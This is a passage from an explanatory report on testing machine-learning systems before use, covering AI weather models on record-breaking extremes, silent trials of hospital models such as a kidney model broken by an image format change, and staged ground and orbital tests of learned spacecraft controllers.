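| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES correctly predicted the most records, but it predicted 50% more records than occurred, and about two-thirds of its predictions were false alarms. Aurora rarely predicted a record but was usually right when it did. Which model is better depends on how harmful a missed heatwave is compared with a false warning, which weather data don't measure.

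Which model ranks first depends on the scoring method. When Biegert and colleagues measured errors only on days with record-breaking weather, as Zhang and colleagues had in their main comparison, HRES generally came first. This method ignores false alarms, so a forecaster can improve the score by always predicting extremes, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues had recognised the problem and run several other checks. In one, they selected the cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record, and HRES was still more accurate.

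Biegert and colleagues also used a squared error that counts only the part of the range beyond the record. By this measure, the AI models generally did better than HRES in longer forecasts. However, it penalises false alarms more than misses. If the forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature is one degree above it, the penalty is 1; in the reverse case, it is 3. False alarms made up 86% of HRES's total penalty for heat records. A city that would rather open its cooling centres unnecessarily than miss a heatwave should not choose its model by this score.

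A third method converts each model's forecasts into probabilities in the way that best fits the observations, then scores those probabilities. It measures how much useful information the forecasts contain, ignoring any consistent tendency to be too high or too low. The models scored much closer together on this measure, and HRES no longer had a consistent lead. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of forecasts for 2020, found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings. Both studies fitted the conversion to the same weather they used for scoring, so their results are an upper limit on what a weather service could achieve with future forecasts.

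The wind results are harder to attribute to the choice of score. GraphCast missed 91% of the wind records and Pangu-Weather 96%, against 62% for HRES. Both AI models also had a higher share of false alarms among their predictions than HRES did. Together with Van Velthoven and colleagues' result for wind, this makes strong wind the best-supported part of the original finding. However, when Van Velthoven and colleagues considered only the wind records that both HRES and an AI model had predicted, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5.

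### Ensembles further beyond the record

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, because most are trained on the same ERA5 data. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported in June that the team had begun to test this.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based one, using records from 2022. They scored the forecasts with a version of the continuous ranked probability score that counts only the range beyond the record. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based one, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the improvements shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the four did better, but a small version of GenCast did 29% worse.

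They then looked at records broken by a wide margin. For each place and month, they calculated the standard deviation of the most extreme value from year to year, and moved the threshold up to two standard deviations beyond the old record. If the AI ensembles could not forecast values far beyond the old record, their advantage should shrink as the threshold moves further out. For heat, the advantage grew to between 55% and 62% two days ahead.

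Most of that gain came from occasions when no such record occurred. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extreme heat records about eight times as often as they appeared in ERA5, so an AI ensemble could do better just by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 cases that year went that far beyond the record, counting each grid cell and time separately. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, even though its overall score was 61% better. The results for cold are more convincing, because all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble in the 203 cases that went that far beyond the old record.

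This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a heat record in one place may be an ordinary summer day somewhere else. Predicting such a record, like predicting Dubai's rainfall, may require translocation (applying patterns learned from other regions) rather than extrapolation.

The way an ensemble is built also seems to matter. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, made ensembles from older AI models by running each from 50 slightly different starting states. This narrowed but did not close the gap with the physics-based ensemble. The AI version of ECMWF's ensemble, which its developers had trained to produce a range of forecasts, did better than these. All the AI models forecast extreme temperatures better than extreme rain, which Zhang and colleagues had left out because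 rainfall in ERA5 is unreliable.

For single forecasts of strong wind, the case for physics-based models is still good. For heat, the best AI ensembles are now at least as good as the physics-based ensemble and probably better, although nearly all the evidence comes from one year.

### Delays, missing data and human decisions

Stored records are tidier than the data a model receives in use. A hospital record may list a blood test result under the time when the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory sent the result an hour later. If researchers give the model the result at the earlier time, it has the result an hour sooner than it would in use, and hours matter in sepsis. Staff may also have corrected wrong entries or filled in missing ones before researchers extract the data. If a monitor loses its connection for twenty minutes, a live model has to produce a score without the monitor's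 readings, but the stored record may not show the gap.

Forecasts made from ERA5 have a similar advantage. At midnight and noon UTC, ERA5's estimate of the starting conditions includes observations made up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for HRES. A live forecast would have to wait nine hours to use all of those observations. Zhang and colleagues point out that this favoured the AI models in their comparison, which makes HRES's better results on records more impressive. Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem in their main comparison by using AI forecasts that started from ECMWF's operational data.

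Past records don't show how people would have responded to an alert or forecast. The Michigan records contain the times at which patients received antibiotics, but they cannot show whether an alert would have led a nurse to act sooner, or how quickly staff would start to ignore alerts when seven out of eight are false. The weather comparisons also leave out how forecasters would respond. Wessel and colleagues counted a heat record as missed only if none of WeatherNext 2's 64 ensemble members reached it. One member in 64 amounts to a forecast probability of less than 2%, and few forecasters would issue a heat warning on that basis.

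## Live runs before anyone relies on the output

In a silent trial, a hospital finds out how a model handles late results, missing entries and new equipment before the model can affect a patient. Weather centres run new forecasting systems alongside the old ones for the same reason.

### How a silent trial works

1. The team fixes the model, the score at which it would raise an alert, and the software that prepares its inputs. If any of these changed halfway through, the results would describe a mixture of two systems.
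2. Engineers connect the model to the hospital's live data, so that it gets each scan or test result no earlier than staff do.
3. The system stores every prediction, with its time, where the treating team cannot see it.
4. Once the patients have recovered, fallen ill or had surgery, researchers compare the outcomes with the stored predictions.

If clinicians act on a correct alert, their treatment can prevent the predicted illness and make the alert look like a false alarm. Hiding the model's outputs from them avoids this, although ordinary care still prevents some of the illnesses that the model predicts.

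*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. Suppose a hospital admits 30 patients a day and 2% of them develop the illness the model predicts. Collecting 50 cases would take about 12 weeks. If the model instead predicts death within six months, researchers have to wait six months after the last prediction to check it. Even 50 cases give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model catches 40 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 66% and 90%.

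The team should decide before the trial starts which results would lead to clinical use and which would end the project, because people who have spent years on a model can usually find some measure afterwards that makes it look good enough. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring calibration, the number of alerts and performance in subgroups, as well as overall accuracy. For models already in use, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes suspending a system when required inputs are missing or its performance leaves predefined limits. A silent trial can use the same kind of rule. For example, a hospital might require that 95% of scores arrive within ten minutes and that no ward would get more than five alerts a day.

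### What hospitals have measured

A scoping review led by Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for running such trials. Scoping reviews map existing research without pooling the results, so this one gives no average success rate.

The trials varied widely in method and in what they measured. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says that some used AI metrics with no clinical use, and that others reported the bare minimum, without detailing how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist for such trials. *Artificial intelligence in context* describes them as underused for checking whether a model is fair to local patients and for involving those patients in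 the evaluation.

The number of studies in a review depends heavily on what the reviewers include. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of clinical AI after development, including silent runs, monitoring and governance, and kept only 18. They found that direct evidence from live use was limited, came mostly from high-income settings and was skewed towards radiology.

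### A kidney model that failed on a file format

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The condition often goes away, but some children need surgery, and finding out which ones can take years of ultrasounds and sometimes painful tests. The hospital's researchers built the model to estimate from two ultrasound images whether a kidney is obstructed, meaning that the child will eventually need an operation.

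Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020 and reported the results in *The silent trial*. The clinical team treated the children as usual, and a separate research team recorded the predictions.

| Test | Kidney scans | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
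| First silent trial, after the repair | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The original model classified every kidney in the first silent trial as obstructed. Its sensitivity was therefore perfect, which shows why a trial should never report sensitivity alone.

Kwong and colleagues considered three explanations. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61. The share of obstructed kidneys on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The images also looked different, even though they had been prepared in the same way. The researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, but this raised the AUC only to 0.51.

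They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. JPEG discards fine detail to save space, while PNG keeps every pixel exactly. Running the new images through the same preparation steps did not help, but then saving them as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUC to 0.84. Adding age and side to the repaired version raised it only to 0.85, so the change in patients had mattered little.

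The team could probably have detected the fault in days. The model's AUC was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.50. Scoring 523 kidneys at random would have produced a much wider interval, so the model had presumably given almost every image the same score. The team could have seen this by plotting the first few dozen scores, without waiting to learn which children needed surgery.

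The researchers had used the first silent trial to find the repair, so its data could no longer test the repair independently. They therefore retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial. The AUC of 0.92 in that trial is the best evidence that the repair worked. Even with that AUC, most warnings would be false alarms. With 75 obstructed kidneys among the 711, the figures imply about 74 correct warnings and 305 false ones, so a warning would be right about a fifth of the time. A negative result would be far more reliable, because the model missed only about one obstructed kidney.

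The subgroup results are less reassuring than they look. Kwong and colleagues report specificity above 50% in every subgroup, but their table gives 48% for children with swelling on the left side. Sensitivity in girls was 100%, but that figure comes from six scans of obstructed kidneys and is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

### Smaller drops, and none

Few silent trials report such a collapse. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicts whether children with heart disease will have a short or long stay ran silently for six months on about 1,050 admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports an average accuracy of 77.6%, consistent with the earlier test.

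The performance of other models fell slightly. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over a 13-month silent test with 5,882 appointments. The researchers attribute part of the fall to changes in the data. The model relied most on the recorded reason for the appointment, and the share of appointments without one dropped from about 13–15% in 2015–2019 to 5–6% a few years later. Staff were apparently filling in the form more carefully, which improved the records but made them less like the training data.

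*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. In three months of silent use, the system did somewhat worse than it had on past notes, and its severity grades matched human reviewers' in 62% of 884 notes. The study calls the system's detection performance robust, which seems fair for finding side effects but generous for grading their severity.

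### Faults outside the model

A held-out test begins with a prepared image and ends with a score, but in a live run, software must also find the right patients, fetch their data, start the calculation and deliver the result in time. Campanella and colleagues built STEP to manage these steps for models that read digital images of tissue slides. It searches the laboratory's records for new cases at set intervals, submits each slide once, and logs what happened to it. Three institutions have used it to run EAGLE, a model that predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung cancer has a mutation in the EGFR gene.

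STEP records four kinds of failure: the system doesn't find an eligible patient, the slide is unavailable, the calculation fails, or the result arrives too late to be useful. Campanella and colleagues describe the software but give no failure rates. A made-up example shows why the rates matter. Suppose 100 patients have the mutation. The system overlooks 10 of them, 5 calculations fail, and 5 results come too late. If the model detects 90% of the remaining 80, only 72 patients benefit, although its sensitivity in a laboratory test would be 90%.

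PACS-AI, a platform for medical imaging models, is installed at six Canadian hospitals. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports on three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries at the Montreal Heart Institute. Clinicians there can see the results, so this was live use and not a silent trial. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the platform started 607 jobs, of which 92 (15%) failed.

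That figure overstates the problem. All 92 failures occurred because the patient's file contained no images of the type the model needs, so the platform rejected the job before the model ran. Every job with suitable images finished. A better rule for selecting files might remove most of the failures without changing the models.

The team found other faults when it audited its whole collection of models. Some heart-ultrasound models could not run because a component that recognises the camera view was missing. Several other models lacked the files that hold their trained weights, and the information sheet for one listed the wrong type of scan. None of these models had reached clinicians. The team also found that different versions of PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, processed images differently. As with the JPEG problem in Toronto, this made results inconsistent even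 though neither the patient nor the model had changed.

Kadoury and colleagues now send each model out with ten benchmark scans, and the receiving hospital checks that the model reproduces the original predictions. This should catch a fault that affects every scan, but a check on ten random scans would miss a fault affecting one scan in ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

The clinicians' ratings show other problems that arise in use. Clinicians approved 78% of the 638 reports they rated. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 cited a missed finding, 19 cited the wrong images or the wrong side of the body, and 14 cited a delay. Clinicians rated only about 15% of reports and looked more often at flagged or disputed cases, so the 78% approval rate is not an estimate of accuracy.

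In a live comparison, a problem with the reference test can also look like a model error. One of the Montreal models estimates how strongly the heart pumps, and researchers checked it against an ultrasound done within seven days. Agreement was worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later. Pumping strength can change in the days after a heart attack, so some of the apparent error may come from the delay.

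### Parallel runs at weather centres

ECMWF ran early versions of the AIFS four times a day from October 2023, about 16 months before the first operational version. Unlike in a silent trial, the output of this parallel run was public. Publishing the output compromises the test less than it would in a hospital, because a forecast does not change the weather it is scored against.

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes a conspicuous fault that the long run did not prevent. At certain grid points, including one in the Fens of eastern England and one in southern Mongolia, the version that produces a single forecast predicted rain day after day under clear skies. The amount was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm.

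ECMWF traced the fault to soil moisture. Training had given this variable too much weight, and the model had learned a physically wrong link between it and rainfall. ECMWF cut the weight by a factor of 100, retrained the model, and put the new version into service on 31 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Soil moisture was one of the variables added for the operational version, so months of running earlier versions could not have revealed the fault. This is the practical reason for freezing a model before a live test.

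The repair barely changed the model's overall skill, because a few spots of false rain have little effect on a global average. But a farmer in the Fens would notice if 25 mm of forecast rain never fell. Forecasters can find such faults more easily by looking at maps than by checking a global score.

ECMWF publishes its known faults, including those it has not yet fixed. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* does this for the ensemble version.

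| Fault | Version | Status in ECMWF's lists |
|---|---|---|
| False rain at fixed points | Single | Fixed in July 2025 |
| Fields too smooth, with too little detail below 1,000 km | Single | Reduced in later versions |
| Strongest winds around cyclones too weak | Single | No fix listed |
| Impossible values beneath high ground, mainly after day 10 | Ensemble | Under investigation |
| Forecasts within the ensemble too far apart | Ensemble | Adjustment under investigation |
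| Traces of rain in deserts | Both | Under investigation for the ensemble |

Few of these faults would make the forecasts useless, especially for people who can also consult the physics-based system. The lists also include strengths. The AIFS's temperature forecasts are often much more accurate than the IFS's in places where ERA5's near-surface temperatures are inconsistent with those of the air above.

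### From reanalysis to today's weather

The AIFS is trained mostly on ERA5 but starts its forecasts from the current IFS's analysis of the weather. ECMWF produces ERA5 with an older version of the IFS, which it keeps fixed so that the record stays consistent. ERA5 and the current analysis can therefore differ for the same morning.

Suppose the newer system keeps snow on the ground longer in spring, so its analysis is 1 °C colder near the surface than ERA5 would be. A model trained only on ERA5 cannot distinguish this software difference from real weather, so it may carry the cold through the whole forecast. Converting the analysis to the model's coarser grid, as ECMWF does for the second version of the AIFS ensemble, makes the format match but doesn't remove this kind of difference.

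Developers usually respond by training a model on several decades of ERA5 and then, more briefly, on recent operational analyses. The second stage adapts the model to the inputs it will receive in live use. But those analyses cover fewer years and fewer rare events, and they go out of date when the centre upgrades its physics-based system.

Before the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF tested for this problem directly. It ran the new AIFS ensemble twice on weather from January to March 2026, starting once from the old IFS's analyses and once from the new IFS's. The model and dates were the same, so any difference in skill had to come from the starting conditions. ECMWF also scheduled a release-candidate phase of about one working month, beginning in late March, so users could try the new system before the switch on 12 May.

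### Why hurricanes need a longer test

A month-long live run in spring misses the Atlantic hurricane season, which runs from June to November. Hurricanes are an important test because the AIFS forecasts strong winds poorly. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, too far to resolve the narrow ring of peak winds around the eye, and smoothing weakens the forecast winds further. NOAA's learned model also had trouble with storm intensity in tests.

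A fair real-time score counts only forecasts that were ready when forecasters had to write their warnings. The AIFS computes a forecast quickly, but it cannot start until the IFS's analysis is complete, so its speed saves less time than it might seem. The score should also compare models on the same storms and dates. For example, two models might each have track errors of 100 km for an easy storm and 300 km for a hard one. If one was offline during the hard storm, its average error would be 100 km and the other's 200 km, although they are equally accurate.

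Even a full storm season is a small sample, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same errors. A model can look excellent after a year when most storms followed a pattern it forecasts well.

### What hidden predictions cannot reveal

A silent trial, in which the model runs beside care without influencing any decision, can estimate how many alerts a nurse would get each day but not how many she would answer. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that running a model this way is no evidence of benefit. Once an alert leads to action, the evaluation should cover the model, staff and treatment together. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends a randomised comparison where possible. It also warns that close agreement between staff and model can mean either that staff trust the model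 for good reason or that they have stopped checking it.

The same model can help some users far more than others. One of the Montreal models grades the function of the heart's right ventricle. Kadoury and colleagues report that with its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and medical students' from 43.5% to 64.0%. A silent run would have measured the model's own accuracy and missed this difference, because nobody would have seen its answers.

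## Spacecraft tests on the ground and in orbit

A silent trial would reveal little about a learned spacecraft controller, because if its commands never reached the satellite's motors, it would never have to recover from its own mistakes. Engineers therefore let it steer from the first test. They begin in a simulation and then replace parts of the simulation with real equipment.

### The test ladder

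Operators hesitate to fly AI controllers that have had little testing, and the controllers get little testing because operators hesitate to fly them. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, call this the "trust gap". They propose to close it with a series of increasingly realistic tests:

| Test | What it adds | What it can newly reveal |
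|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Textbook equations of motion | Whether the controller works at all, and which rare conditions make it fail |
| Detailed simulation | Models of the craft's parts, checked against spacecraft data | Effects of equipment limits, such as a motor that is already at full power |
| Processor in the loop | The type of computer that will fly | Slow calculations, badly timed commands and misread messages |
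| Hardware in the loop | Real control boards, motors or sensors | Parts that respond differently from their models |
| Physical emulation | Robots or test platforms that move like the spacecraft | Trouble with cameras, physical contact and real-world noise |
| Flight | The whole craft in space | Anything the ground tests left out |

"In the loop" means that the simulator reacts to the controller's commands. Traditional processor tests often replay recorded data. Suppose a satellite needs 60 seconds to settle after a turn, but its controller sends a new target direction every 20 seconds. The controller would pass a replay test because the processor produces a sensible target on time for each recorded input. In a closed loop, the satellite would never settle because each new target would arrive while it was still swinging from the last turn.

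A more advanced test can be less realistic in some ways. An emulation laboratory may shrink 1,000 metres in space to 1 metre, so a robotic arm that is 1 centimetre out of place represents a satellite 10 metres out of place. A controller that copes with errors of this size is probably robust, but the errors come partly from friction and air resistance, which hardly affect a satellite in orbit.

### A CubeSat from simulation to orbit

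Hobbs and colleagues applied most of this ladder to a controller for a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre units. Most of the team work at the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. The satellite had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. No orientation satisfies both requirements if the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the chosen direction.

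A neural network chose where the satellite should point, and the existing control system turned it, so the network didn't have to control the motors directly. Its developers trained it in a simple simulation, searched for failures with adaptive stress testing, and then moved on to a more detailed simulation. They skipped physical emulation, mainly because the network did not use a camera or similar sensor.

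Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. The processor tests exposed two problems that the simulations had not. The software miscalculated the target directions, and it sent new targets too often for the satellite to settle between turns. The team fixed both on the ground, where repeating a test costs little.

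In orbit, the satellite followed the chosen direction until the Sun came too close, then turned away. After about 1,250 seconds it was more than 30 degrees from the chosen direction, but it stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun throughout. The simple simulation, the processor tests and the hardware tests closely matched the flight. The attitude error was usually below 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after a large turn.

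The match shows that the simulators reproduce the flight when given the right starting conditions, but not how well the team could have predicted it. Hobbs and colleagues made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion. They reasonably point out that nobody could have known these precisely days or weeks ahead. For a stricter test, they could have simulated many plausible starting conditions, published the range of results before launch, and checked whether the flight stayed within it.

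Even the simple simulation matched the flight well, so the processor tests were valuable mainly for the two faults they exposed. The hardware tests could have gone further by measuring the force that the motors actually produced and by injecting faults such as a failing sensor. Because the team injected no such faults, the close match applies only to a healthy satellite.

### LeLaR's thirteen manoeuvres

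The controller that *LeLaR* describes had a harder task because it directly commanded the InnoCube satellite's reaction wheels. These are small flywheels inside the satellite. When a motor speeds one up, the satellite turns the other way. Once a second, the network took in 39 numbers, including the satellite's orientation, rotation and wheel speeds, and returned a command for each of the three wheels.

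The developers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tried actions in a simulation and received a numerical reward for good results. They varied the simulated satellite so that the network would not depend on exact values. For example, they changed the satellite's resistance to turning about each axis by up to 15%, and added sensor noise based on measurements of a duplicate satellite in a vacuum chamber. When operators tightened the safety limits after launch, the developers retrained the network in simulation with the new limits.

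The real wheels had faults that the simulation did not include. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after it was switched on, and each wheel started at a different time. Wheels sometimes stopped responding near zero speed, and their measured speed could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The developers could have added these faults to the simulation and retrained the network, but chose not to because they wanted to see whether it could handle them without training on them.

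They ran two main experiments in December 2025. In one, the satellite made seven turns, six of them from the same starting orientation. In the other, it made six different turns. A turn counted as successful if the measured error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| | Seven mostly identical turns | Six different turns |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, successful turns | 7 | 6 |
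| Average time to settle in orbit | 66 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Average time to settle in simulation | 34 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Conventional controller, successful turns | 3 | 2 |

The learned controller reached the same accuracy in orbit as in simulation but took nearly twice as long to get there. For a satellite that has to point at a target before the target passes out of view, the delay could matter more than a fraction of a degree of pointing error.

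The comparison with the conventional controller is unfair, and *LeLaR* presents it only as context. InnoCube's engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission whose strictest requirement was an accuracy of 17 degrees. It completed all the turns when the researchers relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees for the first experiment and 2 degrees for the second, and its movements were smoother. A conventional controller tuned for 1 degree might have matched the network.

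The 1-degree figure also depends on how the satellite measured its orientation. It could not accurately determine its direction from the stars, so the experiments used only gyroscopes, and the software estimated how far the satellite had turned by adding up the rotation they measured. If a gyroscope read 0.01 degrees per second too high, the estimate would drift by 0.6 degrees in a minute, and the controller would turn the satellite to follow the false reading. The experiments therefore show that the network could bring the measured error close to zero, which is enough to test the controller but not to establish where the satellite was pointing.

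The original network was also meant to slow the satellite's reaction wheels, but the developers have yet to test this in orbit. Small outside forces gradually make the wheels spin faster, so a satellite must slow them from time to time, usually with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. This takes more than 33 minutes, but the operators limited each experiment to 15 minutes for safety and power reasons.

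### Astrobee on the International Space Station

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimetres wide, that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its standard controller with one trained by reinforcement learning. In *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, this was the first time reinforcement learning had been used to control a free-flying robot in space.

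The team did not know in advance whether Astrobee would be carrying equipment, which would change its mass, so they trained the network with a range of masses (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*). They used 10,000 simulated environments at once, starting with an easy target half a metre away. Over 22 levels, they varied the target's distance and direction and changed the robot's mass by up to 1.5 kilograms from its usual 9.1.

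They then tested three networks in the training simulator. A test succeeded if the robot ended up within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its target, the same tolerance that Astrobee's standard controller uses.

| Network | Success at normal mass | Success when mass varied by up to 9.1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without gradual levels | 10% | 9% |
| Trained with levels, later flown | 92% | 89% |
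| Trained with levels and larger changes in mass | 95% | 92% |

The gradual training helped, but the network used in flight still missed about one target in twelve, even in the simulator where it was trained.

In a different simulator, built by NASA, the team compared the networks with the standard controller on undocking, a straight movement of half a metre. The standard controller moved smoothly at normal mass and with 2 kilograms removed, but swung back and forth with 7 kilograms removed. The network that later flew moved less smoothly than the standard controller at normal mass and performed about as well with the largest change. It was therefore a workable replacement, but the test showed no clear advantage in control.

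The team next tested the network on a real Astrobee floating on air over a granite table. The robot undocked both with and without a robotic arm attached. The table allows movement in only two directions and rotation about one axis, so the flight was the first hardware test of movement in all directions.

On the station, the robot undocked, rotated, moved to another position and docked again under the network's control. It stopped short of the half-metre undocking target but within the 10-centimetre tolerance, which was fairly generous at a fifth of the distance. Stewart and colleagues compare the flight with a simulation of the same network, so the comparison does not show whether the standard controller would have done better.

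Stewart and colleagues do not report a success rate for the flight. If it consisted of one manoeuvre of each of the four kinds, a controller that succeeded at only 70% of manoeuvres would still complete all four about a quarter of the time. The team had no time to fly the other two networks and tested changes in mass only on the ground. They believe the remaining simulation results would also have held up on the station, but they did not test those results in flight.

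### A cloud detector trained on another satellite's images

The physics of a turning satellite is well known, so engineers can simulate it fairly accurately. Simulating what a particular camera will record in orbit is harder, because lighting, viewing angle and sensor faults all affect the image. The difference between training data and flight data may therefore be larger for models that process images.

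SpIRIT, a small satellite led by the University of Melbourne, carried a model that classified images of the Earth as cloudy or clear. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues had trained it on 76,800 image tiles from another satellite, Sentinel-2. SpIRIT's camera was different, with each pixel covering about 200 metres on the ground. *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite* reports that on 128 images taken in orbit, the model had an AUC of 0.555, barely better than guessing, and classified only 42% of them correctly.

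The obvious remedy would have been to send the images to Earth, label them, retrain the model and send it back. But SpIRIT could transmit only about 1 megabyte a day, shared with other experiments, and a full image took up 6 to 7. Sending all 128 would have taken more than two years. The team therefore kept the images on board and worked out the labels on the ground:

1. The satellite sent the time and location of each image, along with the model's score.
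2. The team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that location in ERA5. If the average was above 20%, they labelled the image cloudy.
3. If the 36 values differed too much, the satellite sent a small preview, and a person chose the label.
4. The team picked the ten images on which the model and the weather data disagreed most, and sent only their labels to the satellite.
5. The satellite retrained the last layer of the model on those ten images.

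People had to label only 27 of the 128 images. The other labels depended on ERA5, which can place a cloud in the wrong spot.

The team planned to run the updated model on all 118 remaining images, but recovered results for only 20 before failures on the spacecraft ended the work. The original model was right on 2 of those 20. Adjusting its scores and decision threshold without retraining raised this to 8, and retraining raised it to 19.

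These 20 images are weak evidence of such a large improvement. Seventeen were cloudy, so a program that called every image cloudy would have been right 17 times. Only the three clear images could show whether the model had learned to tell the difference, and it classified two of them correctly. That result is compatible with a true success rate on clear images anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The original model also did much worse on these 20 images than on the full set, so the gain would probably have been smaller across all the images.

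After retraining, the model called 18 of the 20 images cloudy, compared with 3 before. The direction of this change is also puzzling, because all ten images used for retraining were labelled "clear", and training on them should have made the model call more images clear. Joukhadar and colleagues stress that the sample is small and uneven. Their flight is good evidence that a satellite can retrain a model with very little communication, but weak evidence of the new model's accuracy.

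### Learning to follow the Moon

In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) from Caltech and the Aerospace Corporation trained a model on a CubeSat and then let its output steer the satellite. The task was to find the Moon in images from a heat-sensing camera and keep it centred. The team ran 12 experiments over about a year.

Before launch, the network had learned general visual features by imitating a larger model on about 14 million varied images. Some flight images were overexposed, the Moon's phase varied, and many images had streaks, which the team thinks appeared when the Sun crossed the camera's view during a turn.

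The team selected 40 Moon images, labelled them on the ground and sent the labels to the satellite. The labels took up 172 kilobytes, whereas a complete retrained model would have needed 6.5 megabytes. The onboard training took about 13 minutes. Unlike on SpIRIT, it taught the network a new task, so there is no earlier version to compare the result with.

The team measured accuracy by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true shapes divided by the total area that either covers. The average over all classes exceeded 0.9. If the only classes are the Moon and the background, the score for the Moon could be well below that average. Suppose the predicted and true Moons each cover 100 pixels and share 90. The Moon scores 90/110, or 0.82. The background fills nearly all of the picture and scores almost 1, so the average is 0.91. The test set was also only eight images, 20%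 of the 40 available.

Following the Moon took several attempts:

| Date | Gain | Average distance from the centre in the first three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | – | Software crashed |
| 10 December | 2 | 168 pixels |
| 6 January 2026 | 2 | 200 pixels |
| 9 January | 2 | 580 pixels |
| 10 January | 1 | 177 pixels |
| 26 January | 0.5 | 7 pixels |
| 30 January | 0.5 | 14 pixels |

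Distances can exceed the size of the picture because the software sometimes estimated that the Moon was outside it. The gain sets how far the satellite turns in response to an error. The team had set it to 2 by mistake, so when the Moon appeared 10 pixels to the left, the satellite tried to turn by 20. The camera software also stored four frames before processing them. At one frame per second, the satellite was reacting to where the Moon had been a few seconds earlier.

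A simplified calculation shows why delay and gain are a bad combination. Let e(n) be the error at step n and k the gain, and suppose that each correction is based on an image one step old:

e(n+1) = e(n) − k · e(n−1)

If the error starts at 10 pixels for two steps, it continues as follows:

- **k = 2:** −10, −30, −10, 50. The swings grow.
- **k = 1:** 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10. The swings never die out.
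- **k = 0.5:** 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25. The satellite settles.

The flights followed a similar pattern, although a real satellite does not complete each turn in a single step. With a gain of 1, the satellite still swung from side to side, perhaps partly because a smoothing filter added more delay. The two stable runs came after the team halved the gain, switched off the filter, reduced the stored frames to one and doubled the frame rate. The team made several of these changes together, so it is unclear from the flights how much each contributed.

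All five January runs used the same trained network, but three went badly and two went well. The network's score for recognising the Moon therefore could not have been used to predict which runs would succeed. The failures came from the software between the network and the satellite's motors, so an accurate network did not guarantee a stable system. The same was true of the learned components in climate models.

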